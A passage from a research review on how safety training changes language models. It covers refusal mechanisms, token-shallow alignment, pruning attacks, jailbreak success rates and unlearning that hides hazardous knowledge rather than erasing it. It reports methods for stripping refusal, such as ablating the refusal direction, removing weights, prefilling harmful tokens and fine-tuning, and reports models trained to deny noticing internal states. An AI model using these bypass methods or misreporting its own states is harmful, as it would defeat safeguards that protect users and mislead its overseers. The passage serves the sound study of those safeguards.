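| Tokens | Training changes the model's word probabilities mainly at the start of a reply | Compare the probabilities before and after training at each position in the reply |
| Weights | Safe behaviour depends on a small change to the weights, or on a small share of them | Measure how far the weights moved, or remove some and check whether the model still refuses |
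| Layers | Training changes the computation mainly in the last few layers | Compare hidden states layer by layer, or patch one layer at a time |

None of these implies another. For example, a model could change its behaviour only in the first five words of a reply, yet use every layer and millions of weights to make that change. The terminology is also confusing. Many papers call the layers nearest the output "deep", so a finding that safety training acts in deep layers can mean that it is shallow in the third sense.

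### Small changes with large effects

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a small model that simply continues text, to produce less toxic language. They treated each MLP as a sum of thousands of small contributions:

MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

The function f returns roughly its input when the input is positive and roughly zero when it is negative. So when the hidden state x matches a key vector k, the MLP adds the corresponding value vector v to the residual stream. The researchers trained a linear probe for toxicity on a large set of labelled comments, then selected the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

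DPO training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, with little loss of fluency. Yet the weights hardly changed, and every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic value vectors were still in place, but the model activated them less.

For example, suppose a toxic vector v has the key (1, 0) and the hidden state is (2, 1). The dot product of the key and the hidden state is 2, so the MLP adds 2v. If training makes the earlier layers shift the hidden state by (−1.9, 0), the dot product falls to 0.1 and the MLP adds only 0.1v, although neither the key nor v has changed.

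In GPT-2 the shift came from many tiny changes in earlier layers. Inactive neurons there have activations slightly below zero, for example −0.1. If training moves such a neuron's value vector by −d, its contribution to the residual stream changes by +0.1d. Each change is negligible, but thousands together moved the hidden state away from the toxic triggers. The toxicity score returned to 0.458 when the researchers strengthened the triggers of just seven toxic vectors, so preference optimisation had bypassed the toxic features without deleting them.

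Safety training thus changed the weights only slightly, but the changes ran through much of the network. In 2023 Samyak Jain and others had found, by contrast, that fine-tuning models on artificial tasks mostly added a "wrapper" in the late layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for diverging from the original model favours many small changes over a few large ones, though they did not test this. Their evidence also concerns a narrow behaviour, since a swear word is a single token, while help with a dangerous request takes a whole reply and the knowledge to write it.

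A small change to a model's weights can have a large effect if it acts on the right inputs. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studies which inputs safety training acts on. The researchers built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with material to perform it on, modelled on requests such as "design a bomb", which is unsafe although "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. They trained small transformers to carry out the tasks, then trained them further to answer every unsafe combination with one fixed token. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning for this second stage, and checked several results on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

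The researchers examined the difference between an MLP's weights before and after safety training:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

This difference, ΔW, acted on unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. Its outputs lay mainly in directions that the original weights could barely produce. If the original weights could produce outputs only along the x axis, and ΔW only along the y axis, the outputs for safe inputs would stay near the x axis and those for unsafe inputs would rise above it. Later layers could then separate the two groups by y value alone.

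In both the artificial models and the Llama models, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the later layers. One direction accounted for about 62% of the variation within the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% within the safe one. Refusals are much more alike than ordinary answers, so one would expect the unsafe cluster to be narrow. This narrowness also helps explain why a single direction can control so much of refusal.

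Jain and colleagues tested whether ΔW causes the safe behaviour by adding more or less of it:

W = W_before + α ΔW

Raising α from 0 to 1 gradually moves the model from its old weights to its safety-trained ones. Raising it beyond 1 made the supervised fine-tuned model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs. This result is stronger evidence than the clusters alone.

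ΔW had little effect on the hidden states of successful jailbreaks, which resembled those of safe inputs. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model processes a jailbreak as if it were safe. This need not conflict with the evidence that models still recognise harm in requests with adversarial suffixes. In the artificial language, nothing counts as unsafe until safety training labels it unsafe, so the model has no earlier concept of harm that could survive a jailbreak. A model trained on ordinary text learns a great deal about harm before safety training. The experiment is therefore much more informative about how training can attach a refusal to certain inputs than about whether jailbroken chat models still recognise harm.

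### How many weights does refusal need?

Lee and colleagues measured how far training moved the weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, asked instead how many weights a finished model needs in order to refuse. For each weight w in Llama 2's 7B and 13B chat models, they estimated how much the model's loss would change if they set that weight to zero:

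importance = |w × gradient of the loss with respect to w|

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 would score 0.1. The researchers averaged the scores over many examples, once for refusals of harmful requests and once for answers to ordinary instructions.

Removing the weights that mattered most for refusals stopped the model from refusing, but it also lowered average accuracy on six tests of comprehension and reasoning from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly the score of random guessing. A model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can refuse, and it uses the same weights to understand the request as for everything else. The researchers therefore narrowed the set to weights that scored highly for refusals but not for ordinary answers, about 3% of the total. Removing only these raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

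About 2.5% of the independent directions in which each weight matrix can write, fewer than 100 out of 4,096, were enough to produce a similar result. In one case, the attack success rate reached 71% under ordinary use while accuracy remained at 0.58.

The 3% figure measures how much of the model serves refusal and little else. Some of the other 97% of the weights may also contribute to refusal, because the method deliberately excludes any weight that serves both refusal and general ability. The attack success rates come from phrase matching, which counts incoherent replies as successes, and a model with an accuracy of 0.5 can have lost nearly two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Wei and colleagues tested only the Llama 2 family, because few strongly safety-trained models had public weights at the time.

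To test whether freezing safety-critical weights would protect refusal, the researchers froze up to 67% of the model's weights, starting with the most critical, and fine-tuned the rest on everyday instructions. After 100 examples, the attack success rate was 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only with just ten examples. Fine-tuning can evidently bypass the original refusal mechanism by changing other weights, so developers can't reliably preserve refusal by freezing the weights it depends on.

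Wei and colleagues also trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads. For more than half of the heads, the probes predicted whether an instruction was harmful with over 95% accuracy, but removing the heads with the most accurate probes weakened refusal less than removing the selected weights did. Many heads carry information about harm but have little influence on refusal. However, several later studies trace much of refusal to a small number of attention heads or neurons.

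### The first few tokens of a reply

Shallowness in tokens is a property of the reply, so it can be described without knowing which weights or layers are involved. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that refusals nearly always open the same way. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

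Base models, which have had no safety training, gave fewer harmful replies when each reply was made to start with a short refusal phrase. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2 7B, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma 7B. Both models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so starting one was enough to make them look safe.

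To test whether safety training does little more than supply that start, the researchers compared the base and chat models' token probabilities at each position in harmful answers written by another model. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest | x, first token)

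Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5, and the rest has a probability of 0.8 once that token appears. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.4. Training that lowers the first probability to 0.001 lowers the product to 0.0008, and the model looks safe. But if the first token appears anyway, the rest is still 80% likely. The real chat model produced a harmful reply 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

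Qi and colleagues attribute this to how models are trained. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, rather than complying at first and then stopping. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so it is never penalized for it.

They tested the explanation by training the chat model further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The changes in token probabilities then extended much further into harmful answers. The rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after 40. Adversarial suffixes also succeeded less often, falling from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests, although the new examples contained no suffixes. Some of that improvement may have come simply from more safety data rather than from depth.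 General helpfulness hardly suffered. The result still shows that token shallowness comes from the choice of training examples and is not inherent to language models.

Other training methods can also affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training and measures how strongly it suppresses each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

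Hidden states can still show that a reply is harmful late in the reply, even when word probabilities change little there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. At these tokens, linear probes separated harmful from harmless text very well, and they did better later in the reply. They did much worse at the tokens the model had just written. A model whose safety training mainly affects the first few tokens may therefore keep a usable signal for harm throughout a reply but fail to use it.

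### Three training methods on three models

Jain and colleagues (2024) compared three training methods in small models of an artificial language. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared methods in larger models of ordinary text in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained each of three base models in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on requests and suitable replies. The second added a written chain of reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which, like DPO, learns from preferred and rejected replies but needs no copy of the original model for comparison.

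The evaluation used 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, which included direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. To measure over-refusal, the evaluation used phrase matching on replies to XSTest's safe questions. Phrase matching suits this test better than Llama Guard 3 because the test only checks whether the model refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | XSTest over-refusal |
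|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (base) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None (base) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Supervised with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None (base) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
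| | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Supervised with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Every kind of training lowered attack success, and nearly every kind made the models refuse far more harmless questions. Plain supervised fine-tuning had the worst combination of attack success and needless refusals in all three models. After this training, about a third of StrongREJECT attacks on Llama still succeeded, and the model refused 59.6% of safe questions. Such a model has probably learned to react to alarming words, the shortcut that Röttger and colleagues suspected in Llama 2.

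Reasoning helped a great deal on StrongREJECT but hardly at all on WildJailbreak, where the difference from plain fine-tuning was within the margin of error for Llama and Qwen. In one reply that may show why, Llama reasoned that creative writing is not harmful and then complied with a disguised request for political misinformation.

ORPO had the lowest attack success everywhere, but the comparison is less controlled than Nguyen and colleagues claim when they describe the training data as fixed across the three methods. Both supervised methods used 20,000 prompts, with 16,000 harmless everyday instructions and 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. ORPO needs a rejected reply for every prompt, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it by matching the 4,000 against the original BeaverTails data. They mention no everyday instructions in this set. If it had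 none, the ORPO models were trained on nearly three times as many safety examples and nothing else, which could explain much of their advantage.

Loss of ability may also have contributed. On 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama scored 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 31.5% after training with reasoning and 28.5% after ORPO, while guessing would give 25%. The paper is also inconsistent about which method works best, since according to a summary in its appendix, reasoning reduced attacks the most. The comparison between supervised fine-tuning with and without reasoning is more reliable, because those models were trained on the same prompts.

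### Does each method build a different refusal mechanism?

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer of each trained model as a difference in means. The directions from the three methods moved away from the base model's direction and from one another. In all three models, the directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In the late layers of Gemma, for example, the plain fine-tuning and ORPO directions still had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8.

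This pattern is hard to attribute to the data. The two supervised methods used the same prompts and ORPO used different ones, so if the prompts had determined the result, the two supervised methods should have been the most alike. In Llama and Qwen, the direction's strength peaked in the middle layers after plain fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose only gradually after training with reasoning. This could mean that reasoning spreads refusal over more layers, as the researchers propose. But when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, whether it will refuse may not yet be settled at the end of the prompt, so a weak signal there would be unsurprising.

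Earlier work found that base models have something like a refusal direction, and that chat models rely on a different one. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), the chat version of Gemma 2 9B refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 0%, but removing the base model's direction only reduced it to 87%. In the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B, removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, so that chat model seems to have inherited much of its refusal mechanism from the base model. Du and colleagues call the transfer from base to chat unsuccessful in both models, but that description fits the Gemma result much better than the Qwen one.

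To find which parts of each model cause refusals, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a harmful prompt, replaced part of the computation with its counterpart from a harmless prompt, and measured the change in L, the model's score for a refusal word minus its score for a compliant one:

effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

If L is 4 for the harmful prompt, −2 for the harmless one and 1 after patching, the effect is (−3)/(−6) = 0.5, so the patch takes the model halfway to compliance. The replaced part supports refusal if the effect is positive and counteracts it if the effect is negative.

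Patching had the largest effects in the late layers of all nine trained models. This doesn't show that safety training acts mainly there, because replacing a late layer's residual stream at the end of the prompt replaces nearly everything that determines the next word, regardless of which layers computed it.

Patching individual components is more informative, and the results depended as much on the base model as on the training method. After plain fine-tuning, the most influential component in Llama was an attention head that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33. That head's effect shrank to −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. In Gemma, plain fine-tuning and ORPO both produced many components with similar positive effects, between 0.24 and 0.47, so no single one was essential. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under every training method.

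Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning creates a distinct refusal mechanism, largely independent of the model's architecture. The mechanism worked mainly through MLPs in all three models, but the most influential MLP strongly supported refusal in Llama (0.90) and worked against it in Gemma (−0.44) and Qwen (−0.36). The refusal directions support the claim that the mechanism is distinct, but the patching results do not show that it is the same in each model.

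These measurements are also somewhat noisy. When the researchers resampled the prompts for Gemma, the ranking of components after training with reasoning stayed almost the same (an average rank correlation of 0.93), but the rankings after plain fine-tuning and ORPO changed a lot (0.45 and 0.39). For 18 of 256 harmless prompts, the same ORPO model refused in one run but not in the other.

To make refusals both robust and easy to correct, Nguyen and colleagues want refusal to be spread over many components, separate from general ability, and adjustable through small local edits. None of the three training methods they tested achieved all three goals. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering towards refusal lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 36.0% to 17.2% without a clear loss of general knowledge. In Llama, similar steering soon reduced MMLU accuracy to 4% after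 training with reasoning and to zero after the other two methods, which suggests that refusal and general ability overlap there. In Gemma's ORPO model, refusal was spread over many components, but steering a single attention head did not reduce over-refusal. The researchers call this a trilemma, but tests of three offline methods on models of 8 to 9 billion parameters can't show that the goals conflict in principle.

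### The assistant persona and reports about internal states

Safety training usually happens alongside training that turns a text predictor into an assistant with a recognisable character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this default persona to a direction in the model's hidden states. The direction also appears to capture traits of the character types the persona draws on. A hidden state's position along this direction indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual role.

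The researchers found that this position is somewhat fragile. Deliberate prompting can push a model away from the assistant end, and some ordinary conversations cause the same drift unintentionally. Safe behaviour might therefore fail even when a model's harm signal and refusal mechanism are intact, because the model is no longer playing the character that would use them. But position on the axis is a different quantity from willingness to refuse, so a developer who monitors one still needs to check the other.

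Training also affects how models answer questions about themselves. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept to a model's hidden states and tested whether the model could detect it. In control trials they added nothing. "Introspection" here means only that the model reports an added vector more often when there is one, which implies nothing about consciousness.

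The base version of Gemma 3 27B could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The instruction-tuned version could, but it detected only 10.8% of the injections. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to deny having thoughts or internal states, much as it had learned to decline harmful requests. When they removed its refusal direction, detection rose to 63.8%. They saw similar results in four other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

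Detection rates alone exaggerate the improvement, because a model that always reports an injection would detect every one. Macar and colleagues note that refusal mechanisms also reduce false positives, so removing the refusal direction made the model more likely to report injections that had not happened. In a separate experiment, they kept the refusal direction and fine-tuned models on pairs of replies that favoured affirming internal states over denying them. Detection also rose substantially, which supports the idea that a learned habit of denial had suppressed the reports.

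The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B released checkpoints from several stages of its training, and comparing them helped show where the ability to detect injections comes from. Preference optimisation applied to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first, was enough for it to distinguish injections from controls, by a margin of 8.4 percentage points. Post-training thus seems to help create this ability while also teaching the model to deny noticing injections. So when an instruction-tuned model denies noticing anything unusual in its own processing, that is only weak evidence that it detected nothing.

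## Does safety training remove dangerous knowledge or leave it in place?

Safety training scores what a model writes, so a model can score perfectly without losing any knowledge. A model that knows how to make a toxin but always refuses to explain gets the same score as one that never learned how. The difference matters only once someone suppresses the refusals. Llama 3.1's results on WMDP suggest that safety training left much of its hazardous knowledge in place, since it chose the correct multiple-choice answer about as often on hazardous questions it would normally refuse as on the other questions.

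"Knowledge" here means only that a model can produce correct information on a subject under some conditions. Choosing those conditions is hard because a model can fail an ordinary test for several reasons.

### Three reasons a model may not answer

A model may lack the knowledge, or have it and decline to use it. It may also have it in a form that ordinary questions don't reach, for example because it works out the right answer in its middle layers and loses it before the output. Three tests help to separate these states:

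| State of the model | Ordinary question | Refusal suppressed | Brief fine-tuning on some of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the knowledge | Wrong or vague answer | No improvement | Learns those facts only |
| Has it and declines | Refusal | Correct answer | Other facts return too |
| Has it out of reach of ordinary questions | Wrong or incoherent answer | Little improvement | Other facts return too |

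Real models can be in more than one state at once. Unlearning, for example, might only teach a model to refuse. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* (2026) tests this possibility by removing the refusal direction.

The last column depends on holding some facts back, because fine-tuning can also teach a model the facts it is trained on. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger therefore fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts targeted for removal and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the untaught facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. A model that had scored 70% would return to about 62%, which would be very unlikely if the information had gone. In their abstract on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, they also warn that unlearning may look more robust than it is when researchers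 remove facts they have only recently taught the model, instead of facts from its pretraining.

All of these tests change the model or its behaviour. A researcher who only wants to look can translate hidden states into words.

### How the Jacobian lens turns a hidden state into words

A transformer's final matrix turns the last layer's hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Applying this matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer often gives nonsense, because the later layers haven't yet transformed the state into a form the matrix can use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates what those later layers would do on average.

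The method starts with a hidden state h at one layer and one token. Changing any entry of h slightly also changes the final-layer hidden states at that token and later ones. The gradients of every final entry with respect to every entry of h form a grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix. Backpropagation computes this matrix, just as it computes the gradient of a single score.

The Jacobian on a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it happens to be doing with the concept there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over token positions and over 1,000 prompts of the sort a model meets in pretraining:

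J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for t′ at or after t

This gives one matrix J per layer. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by J, normalise the result and apply the model's own final matrix W:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The highest-scoring tokens are words that the hidden state, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to say now or later.

Take a toy model with two words, "fire" and "water", where the final matrix reads the score for "fire" from the first number in the hidden state and the score for "water" from the second. A middle layer holds h = (3, 1). Reading it directly gives 3 for "fire" and 1 for "water". But suppose the later layers, on average, keep 0.2 of the first number and add 0.8 of it to the second. Then, leaving out normalisation,

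J h = (0.2 × 3, 0.8 × 3 + 1 × 1) = (0.6, 3.4)

and the lens reads "water". The direct reading is an older method called the *logit lens*, which amounts to assuming that later layers change nothing. The two agree closely in the last few layers, where the assumption is nearly true, and drift apart earlier. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's output, tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the intermediate steps.

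### What the lens can establish

A list of plausible words could be a by-product of the method, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the lens's "Soccer" direction with its "Rugby" direction and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

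They then split the model's representation of each concept into a combination of at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%, and that effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant lens readings fixed in every layer. This is strong evidence that the model uses the lens part of the representation when it reports what it is thinking of.

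Not every readout has a known meaning. When researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying unrelated text, the concept still appeared in the readout more often than it did without any instruction. A dangerous word could therefore appear in a refusing model's hidden states because the model is avoiding the subject. The word is also weak evidence of ability, since "phishing" may appear whether or not the model could run a convincing fraud.

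An empty readout proves even less, because the lens can miss information the model is using. In one test the model correctly continued a story in the past tense, so it must have represented the tense somehow, but "past" appeared in the readout only when the question was about when the events took place. The lens works with single tokens, its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and it misses most of each concept's representation. Researchers can use it to show that a concept is present, but they need other tests to show that knowledge is absent.

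### Two models that refuse equally well

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, used the Jacobian lens to investigate whether models with the same refusal rate can differ internally. They made two copies of each starting model from Qwen1.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024, in sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy only safety training, using 1,000 prompts with safe replies. They trained the other on harmful replies to the same prompts before giving it the same safety training. They repeated the procedure three times at each size.

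Afterwards, all the models refused almost every harmful request. Average attack success on 320 HarmBench behaviours was below 0.5% for both models in every pair, so a conventional evaluation would not have distinguished them.

The researchers then gave the models 800 harmful prompts, 100 in each of eight categories such as privacy abuse and economic wrongdoing. They took hidden states at four points in each reply (its first token, and a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through) and kept the lens's 20 highest-ranked words at each layer. A language model judged each word twice. In the first pass it decided whether the word named something concrete and relevant to the prompt. In the second it assigned a role, such as harmful goal, means of causing harm, recognition of a hazard, or protective measure. Only relevant words in the first two roles counted:

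gap = average count with earlier harmful training − average count without it

Yang and colleagues averaged the gap over the four points and over layers from 45% to 90% of the way through the network. The 4B model had the largest average gap, at 0.106, and its gap peaked at 0.255 in a layer near the middle. For each of the other two sizes, the paper's eight category results average about 0.07. The gap was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of category and model size.

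A gap of 0.106 means roughly one extra hazardous word for every nine lists of 20. At the peak, the gap is one extra word for every four lists.

To check the language-model judge, people reviewed 700 prompt-word pairs without knowing which model the words came from. They confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms (97.3%). On 100 pairs that two people labelled, their ratings agreed within a preset tolerance 94% of the time. These results make it unlikely that the judge was labelling irrelevant words as relevant, but the audit covers only the first pass, and the count depends just as much on the second.

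The judge in the second pass saw the prompt, the category and the word, but not how the model was using the word, and more human labels wouldn't fix this. "Credentials" could name what a thief wants or what the model is protecting by refusing. The judge can identify the role a word would normally have in a harmful request, but finding out what the word was doing in the hidden states would take interventions like those Gurnee and colleagues made on Claude.

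Yang and colleagues also trained every model on harmful replies again, to see how quickly unsafe behaviour returned:

| Model | Earlier harmful training | Attack success after safety training | After 200 harmful examples | After 1,000 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | No | 0.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| | Yes | 0.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | No | 0.2% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| | Yes | 0.0% | 44.8% | 41.0% |
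| Qwen1.5 7B | No | 0.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| | Yes | 0.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |

The models with earlier harmful training deteriorated faster at first. The difference was clearest in the 4B model, where it was 12 percentage points after 200 examples and had nearly disappeared after 1,000. In the 7B model it was only 4 points after 200 examples, which three runs can't establish when the standard deviation between runs is 7 to 8 points. It is at least as important that 200 harmful examples brought attack success to between 18.5% and 43.3% in models that had seen none since pretraining.

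### How much a gap of a tenth of a word can bear

The experiment provides good evidence for its narrowest conclusion, that two models can refuse equally often and still have measurably different hidden states because of how they were trained. A refusal test would miss this difference.

The comparison provides much less evidence about knowledge. Both models in a pair start from the same pretrained weights, and 1,000 examples can account for very little of what a model knows about fraud or self-harm. The lens probably detects how strongly the hidden states favor certain words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's hidden states so strongly that researchers can identify the subject from them. Earlier training on harmful replies may have left a similar trace.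 Two training histories are too few to tell whether the effect required harmful replies or whether 1,000 harmless but vivid texts about crime would also have produced it.

The training settings also made a lasting trace more likely. Harmful training used batches of 4 examples and safety training used batches of 64, at the same learning rate. One pass through 1,000 examples therefore updated the weights 250 times in the harmful stage and about 16 times in the safety stage. A commercial model gets far more safety training, which might or might not hide the difference. The final round of harmful training also reused the 1,000 examples from the first, so the model may have deteriorated faster partly because it was relearning familiar text.

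The size of the gap is also hard to interpret because it depends heavily on the method used to measure it. In one run of the 4B model, the gap was 0.121 with each model's own Jacobian lens, 0.052 with the logit lens and 0.302 when both models shared a lens fitted to the original. At 0.5B, the logit lens gave a very slightly negative gap. Most methods agree on the direction, but a developer couldn't use the size of the gap as a threshold for safety.

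Yang and colleagues suggest auditing a model's internals before further training when nobody has records of what it learned earlier. This is sensible, and people who fine-tune a downloaded model often lack those records. The observed effects were small and came from three models in one 2024 family, none with more than 7 billion parameters. They are a reason to try the audit on larger models, but not enough to predict what it would find there.

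### When developers try to delete knowledge

Ordinary safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, while unlearning aims to delete it. Che and colleagues' tampering attacks restored much of the biology knowledge that seven of eight unlearning methods had appeared to remove. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked inside unlearned models to find out where the knowledge had gone.

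They analyze MLP neurons, which make the small contributions to the residual stream that Lee and colleagues studied in GPT-2. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. This makes it easier to defend using neurons, the simpler unit. Researchers had largely turned from them to autoencoders because they thought single neurons were too muddled to interpret.

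Shone and Dunlap used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP to test 23 publicly available models that had gone through unlearning. When the models had to choose a letter, accuracy fell towards chance. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), 14 of the 23 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

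A model can rank the correct answer first without knowing it, since that answer may also be the most natural-sounding of the four. The evidence from neurons is harder to dismiss. Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning lowered the scores in two ways.

In the methods that did best on the standard test, some neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but showed little activity on other text. These neurons add noise that disrupts the model's calculation of the answer. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular kind of input triggers. The knowledge is still in the model, but the noise stops the model from using it.

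With other methods, including TAR, the model seems to reach the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the output. These methods also damage the model's ordinary text, which fits the poor fluency that Che and colleagues saw in models trained with TAR.

In some of the models, restoring a small group of neurons to their state before unlearning recovered lost answers, which suggests that unlearning had not erased the facts. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. A Chinese press account of the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), puts the group at a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000. It also reports that two other unlearning methods shifted the hidden states for cybersecurity questions in a consistent direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

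Earlier work had suggested the same. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note from 2024, found that RMU, a widely used unlearning method, works mostly by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when a prompt is hazardous. Removing the junk restored much of the knowledge but not all of it, so RMU may partly damage the knowledge as well as hide it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located weight vectors that hold particular concepts and found that unlearning barely altered them. Preference optimisation similarly bypassed GPT-2's toxic features and left them in the weights.

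People without access to a model's internals can sometimes recover the hidden knowledge too. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft Research study in which models passed the standard tests of forgetting but produced the information when researchers changed the questions. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, researchers recovered the information in 84.3% of tests.

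Deletion after training may still be possible. In the 2025 study of concept vectors, directly ablating those vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less susceptible to attacks. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect that knowledge returns partly because existing methods leave the embedding layer untouched, and they propose editing it as well.

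Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap think a method that truly erased hazardous facts might do worse on today's tests, because those facts are intertwined with harmless ones and both would suffer. The usual tests reward low scores on hazardous questions and high scores on everything else, which a method can achieve through targeted interference. Shone and Dunlap suggest instead separating the dangerous material during the model's initial training. Their study covered public research models, not Claude, and did not test whether the recovered knowledge would help anyone carry out an attack.

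### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

The simplest way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to filter it from the pretraining data. Fine-tuning has repeatedly undone tamper-resistant training within several hundred steps, because the knowledge was already in the weights and the attacker only had to expose it. With a filtered model, the attacker has to obtain the missing material and train the model on it. Retraining can in principle teach a model anything, so a safeguard should be judged by how much retraining it takes to defeat it. Filtered models also give researchers a baseline for testing unlearning. If an unlearned model regains a subject much faster than a model that was never trained on it, the unlearned model must have kept some of that knowledge.

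*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) explains that filtering has its own drawbacks. Labeling an enormous amount of text as harmful or harmless is expensive. Some labels will be wrong, and because larger models learn more from each example, even a few hazardous documents that slip through might teach them a dangerous skill.

Their alternative lets the model read the hazardous text but controls which weights learn from it. Before training, the developers set aside some weights as removable. On a document labelled hazardous, the general weights stay as they are and only the removable ones follow the gradient g:

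W_general ← W_general

W_removable ← W_removable − η g

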